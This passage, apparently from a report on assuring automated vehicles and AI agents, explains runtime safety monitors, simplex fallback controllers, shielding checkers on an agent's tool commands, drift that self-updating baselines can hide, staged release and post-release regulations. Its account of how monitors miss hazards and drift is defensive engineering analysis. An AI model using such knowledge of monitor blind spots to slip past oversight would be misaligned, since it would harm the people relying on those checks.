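1. It calculates the stopping distance, vτ + v²/2a, where v is the speed, τ the delay before the brakes act and a the deceleration. At 10 metres a second (36 kilometres an hour), with a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the result is 5 + 10 = 15 metres.
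2. It estimates how far the sensors can see, perhaps from which of the lampposts on the map the laser scanner detects.
3. It compares the two distances and allows a margin for error. A margin of five metres sets the threshold at 20 metres of visible road.
4. If the sensors see less than that, the fallback begins, and the vehicle slows until the condition holds again. At 5 metres a second it can stop in 5 metres, so 10 metres of visible road is enough.

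The monitor also depends on assumptions about the environment. If rain halves the deceleration, the vehicle needs 25 metres to stop from its original speed, but a monitor designed for dry brakes will still accept 20 metres. Tests can help engineers choose a threshold, but Zheng and colleagues caution that a threshold chosen this way is not a formal guarantee. New conditions may also make the threshold unreliable before anything dangerous happens.

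A larger margin catches more hazards and causes more false alarms. Suppose that the vehicle cannot see far enough at one junction in 10,000.

| Margin | Hazards caught | False alarms at safe junctions | Missed hazards per million junctions | False alarms per million junctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 99% | 1% | 1 | About 10,000 |
| Small | 90% | 0.1% | 10 | About 1,000 |

With the large margin, only about one alarm in a hundred is real. This margin prevents nine more missed hazards than the small one but causes 9,000 more false alarms, so it is the better choice if a missed hazard does more than 1,000 times as much harm as a false alarm. That is very likely if the vehicle responds to an alarm by slowing down for a few seconds. It is less certain if the vehicle stops in traffic, or requests remote help when every other vehicle in the fog is doing the same.

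Real measures of danger are far from perfect. The European Commission tested two of them on recordings of human drivers that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulations. Distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.883, meaning that a randomly chosen crash looked more dangerous than a randomly chosen piece of normal driving about 88 per cent of the time. Time to collision had an AUROC of 0.832. Measures this accurate could help a company spot a trend across its fleet, but they would raise far too many false alarms as a trigger for emergency braking, because almost all driving is normal.

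### A simple controller in reserve

In the *simplex* arrangement, a complex controller drives as long as a monitor's conditions hold. When they fail, the monitor hands control to a much simpler controller, whose behaviour engineers have proved within stated limits. The simpler controller doesn't have to drive well, and it may do nothing except brake in its lane. Zheng and colleagues base their plan for vehicles with large neural networks on this arrangement because it lets engineers make some safety claims without proving anything about the networks.

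The monitor has to act while the simple controller can still succeed. Suppose a lorry is stationary in the road ahead, and the vehicle is travelling at 10 metres a second and needs 15 metres to stop. The monitor checks the gap every tenth of a second. Between checks, the vehicle would move 1 metre closer, and the complex controller might accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, raising the stopping distance to 15.5 metres. The simple controller must therefore take over if the gap is below about 16.5 metres. If the threshold were 15 metres, the gap could be just above it at one check and too short to stop in by the next.

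A gentler version, *shielding*, blocks a single unsafe action and leaves the complex controller in charge. For AI agents, Richard and colleagues describe checkers at the point where the model's text becomes a command to a tool. Such a checker would stop the route agent from deleting a closure from the map without approval, but not from choosing a foolish detour that broke no rule.

A simplex arrangement has two weaknesses that a proof about the simple controller doesn't remove. If both controllers rely on the same description of the scene and a lorry is missing from it, neither will brake. The fallback action may also be wrong for the situation. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical robot that patrols a nuclear store and measures radiation. Above one threshold it slows down, and above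 a higher one it halts and waits for somebody to retrieve it. In both modes it ignores its operators' commands. Slowing down is intended to limit the robot's exposure, but at half the speed it spends twice as long in the radiation on the same route. Halting keeps it from entering areas with more radiation, but it remains exposed where it stopped until somebody retrieves it.

An adaptive system can also run out of fallbacks. Vázquez and colleagues let the adaptive controller on their simulated ship rule out at most four dangerous situations. The controller failed six variants of the test. In all six, the ship's initial chance of a near-collision within 50 situations was above 99 per cent from the worst starting point. The initial risk was just as high in some of the variants the controller handled, so an operator could not have told from that risk alone which variants it would fail.

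### Conditions that nobody stated

The fog monitor would not react to a pickup towed at an angle or to a police officer hidden by traffic, because its only condition concerns visible road. Somebody has to think of a condition before a monitor can check it. Even then, as Zheng and colleagues explain, the condition may take too long to compute or may depend on something no sensor can detect, such as whether a waiting driver intends to pull out. Some newer vehicles use a single AI model to turn camera images into driving decisions. In the United Nations group that writes rules for automated driving, Japan has raised the difficulty of seeing how such models reach decisions. Such a model may also produce no description of the scene for a monitor to check.

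A monitor can instead look for any departure from the system's normal behaviour. It might flag a problem that nobody had named, but engineers still choose what it measures and what counts as normal. For example, the junction rule that learns from unnecessary stops raises its limit for amber lights by one metre after each one. Suppose it makes one such stop a day, and the monitor allows a change of three metres. A monitor that compares each day with the day before will never raise an alarm, while one that compares each day with the day of release will raise one at the fourth stop. Richard and colleagues warn that a self-updating baseline can hide a slow decline in this way, and they recommend keeping a fixed one beside it.

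### Release in stages

Some failures will appear only in use, so companies try to limit how many people are exposed to them at first. They can run new software on board without giving it control and compare its commands with those of the old version. This puts nobody at risk, but other drivers react only to the old version, so the comparison, like a test with replayed traffic, can't show how they would respond to the new one. The company can then release the software to a few vehicles and add more if nothing goes wrong.

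Suppose that 4,000 vehicles each cross 500 junctions a day, and a new version of their software causes one collision per 100,000 crossings. Across the whole fleet, it would cause 20 collisions a day, or 100 in five days. If the company first installs it in 40 vehicles, it should expect one collision in those five days. But there is a 37 per cent chance of none, and the company may then release the fault to the whole fleet. A small trial also cannot reveal problems that arise only in a large fleet, such as the queue for remote help in San Francisco.

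A new software version, a new city or a new agent in a group is an obvious reason to retest after release, but a change in an agent's memory can go unnoticed. Richard and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of the agent as the testers approved it, and occasionally giving that copy a sample of live requests. If the agent in service keeps avoiding Mill Street and the frozen copy doesn't, experience has probably changed the behaviour of the agent in service. Someone still has to find out whether the street is really closed, and repeat the comparison often enough to rule out chance.

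### Linking alarms to claims

A monitor's alarm is of little use to the assurance case if nobody knows which claim depended on the condition that failed. Proposals for *continuous assurance* make that dependence explicit. Abeywickrama and colleagues, for example, link each claim to its evidence, the monitors that check its assumptions, and an estimate of the cost of renewing the evidence. The process then runs in a loop.

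1. A monitor finds that an assumption is false, or a confidence score for the claim drops below a set level, such as 0.95.
2. The software marks the claim as reopened and attaches the record of what happened.
3. After an update or a persistent alarm, engineers sort the affected claims into valid, invalid and uncertain.
4. They decide which of the invalid and uncertain claims to deal with first, based on cost and importance for safety. A computer may be able to rerun a proof, while harder cases need new models and human review.
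5. With new evidence in place, they close the claim and restore or adjust the monitor's threshold.

A monitor at the junction could record the gaps that drivers accept. If the typical gap fell from five seconds towards two, the monitor would trigger a review of the claim about crossing traffic, perhaps before any collision.

The confidence score is the weakest part of the scheme. Zheng and colleagues, who also want assurance cases that change with experience, argue against reducing proofs, simulations and field records to a single score, because each kind of evidence has different limits. A score of 0.96 might combine a flawless proof about the brakes with a poor simulation of drivers, and engineers would need to know which evidence was poor.

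Zheng and colleagues also want to avoid repeating every test after every update. If a new component still meets its contract with the rest of the vehicle, engineers may have to retest only that component. If the update changes how the vehicle describes a scene, several later claims may no longer hold. This approach saves effort only if the contracts include what the other parts depend on. Waymo's school-bus failures came from a dependency of this kind, and American regulators are still examining the remedy.

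The evidence for continuous assurance is thin so far. Abeywickrama and colleagues have built software for the design stage that rewrites part of the argument when one verification tool's results change, but engineers have to link the other tool's results by hand. The robot is an illustration, and the stages for use and for updates are still proposals, so the work does not yet show that reopening claims in this way prevents accidents.

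### What the rules require

Several laws and standards now ask for evidence after release as well as before it.

| Rule | Covers | Status in early December 2026 | Main duty after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 15 and 72 | High-risk AI systems | Rules for high-risk systems postponed to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | Keep performance consistent and collect data on it throughout the system's life |
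| Predetermined change control plans | Medical devices in the United States | In use, at the manufacturer's choice | Make only the changes in the plan, and test them as the plan describes |
| UL 4600 | Autonomous vehicles and similar products | Voluntary standard | Keep the safety case up to date with data from use |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Automated driving systems | Not yet in force | Monitor vehicles in service and report on them |

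The EU AI Act covers both adaptation and interaction. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, especially those arising from interaction with people or other systems. Developers of systems that keep learning must also reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. Article 72 requires developers to analyse interactions with other AI systems where relevant. Cars come under separate EU approval rules, so most of these duties don't apply to them directly. The duties could apply to an agent that a city uses as a safety component in managing traffic.

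The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a manufacturer get a plan for future changes approved along with the device. The plan describes each change, how the manufacturer will make and test it, and its benefits and risks. For example, a company might use images from a new scanner to retrain software that reads heart scans, provided that the software still meets a stated accuracy. A change that stays within the plan needs no new application. The AI Act has a similar provision for changes that the developer of a learning system has specified in advance. Such plans work well for a change that somebody decides to make, or for learning within a strict limit, such as a cap on the junction rule's distance for amber lights. It is much harder to write a plan for whatever notes an agent may leave in its memory.

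UL 4600 calls for a safety case, which is an assurance case about safety, and an independent assessment of that case. It does not set a road test that vehicles must pass. Philip Koopman, who asked what an earthquake would have done to Waymo's fleet, led the original drafting. The standard attaches measurements with thresholds to the claims in the case. If the case claims that vehicles stop for school buses, each failure to stop counts against the claim, even when nobody is hurt.

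The UN regulation takes a similar approach. At a session in March, Japan's representative explained that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass/fail criteria (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations*, 2026). A UN forum approved the rules in June (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026), but that vote did not bring the regulation into force. According to the official notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026), it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the countries in the underlying agreement object within six months, so the earliest adoption date is 30 January 2027.

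Officials are already working on gaps in Regulation No. 185. In October 2026, Britain pointed out that some of the regulation's requirements have no matching provision for assessing them. In an assurance case, these would be claims without evidence. Another British paper raised the possibility of new requirements for vehicles that expect remote help and don't get it, as happened in San Francisco. GlobalAutoRegs lists at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029. The United States is not part of the agreement behind the regulation. Its regulator is updating voluntary guidance instead, and will take comments until at least July 2027.

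### The public as test subjects

Learning from use raises a moral problem. Passengers can refuse a ride in a robotaxi, but the pedestrians it passes never agreed to help test it. Researchers testing a new drug normally need the consent of everyone who takes it, but a robotaxi company cannot get consent from everyone in a city.

One reply is that some evidence can only be collected after release. Nobody can observe how drivers adapt to a vehicle that isn't on the road, and Richard and colleagues accept that part of the evidence about agents has to come from service. Monitoring also doesn't create the danger, since a company that released the same vehicle without collecting data would expose the public to the same risk and learn less.

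Supporters of early release also argue that delay leads to more deaths. On Waymo's figures, human drivers would have about 31 more crashes with injuries than its cars over ten million miles. This is a good argument for keeping a service with a long record on the road, but a weak one for a first release, which has no record yet. It also cannot justify a fault that the company could have removed.

The objection is therefore strongest when public use reveals something engineers could have learned without it. A ground test would have exposed Ariane 5's fault, and engineers could have worked out without carrying passengers that a car should not drive slowly into deep water. A company that wants to learn from public use should have to explain why it could not have got the evidence from simulation, a test track or software that runs without controlling the vehicle. It should also state in advance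 how much harm it expects at each stage and what would make it stop. In the example with 40 vehicles, the company would have to tell a regulator that a fault of the assumed size would probably cause one collision before anyone noticed it.

Sharing lessons from incidents would help too. An undated proposal in the UN forum, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would require manufacturers of automated lane-keeping systems to report critical incidents, and would give authorities 14 days to enter the remedies in a shared database. Authorities in other countries could then check their own vehicles for the same fault before it hurt somebody else.
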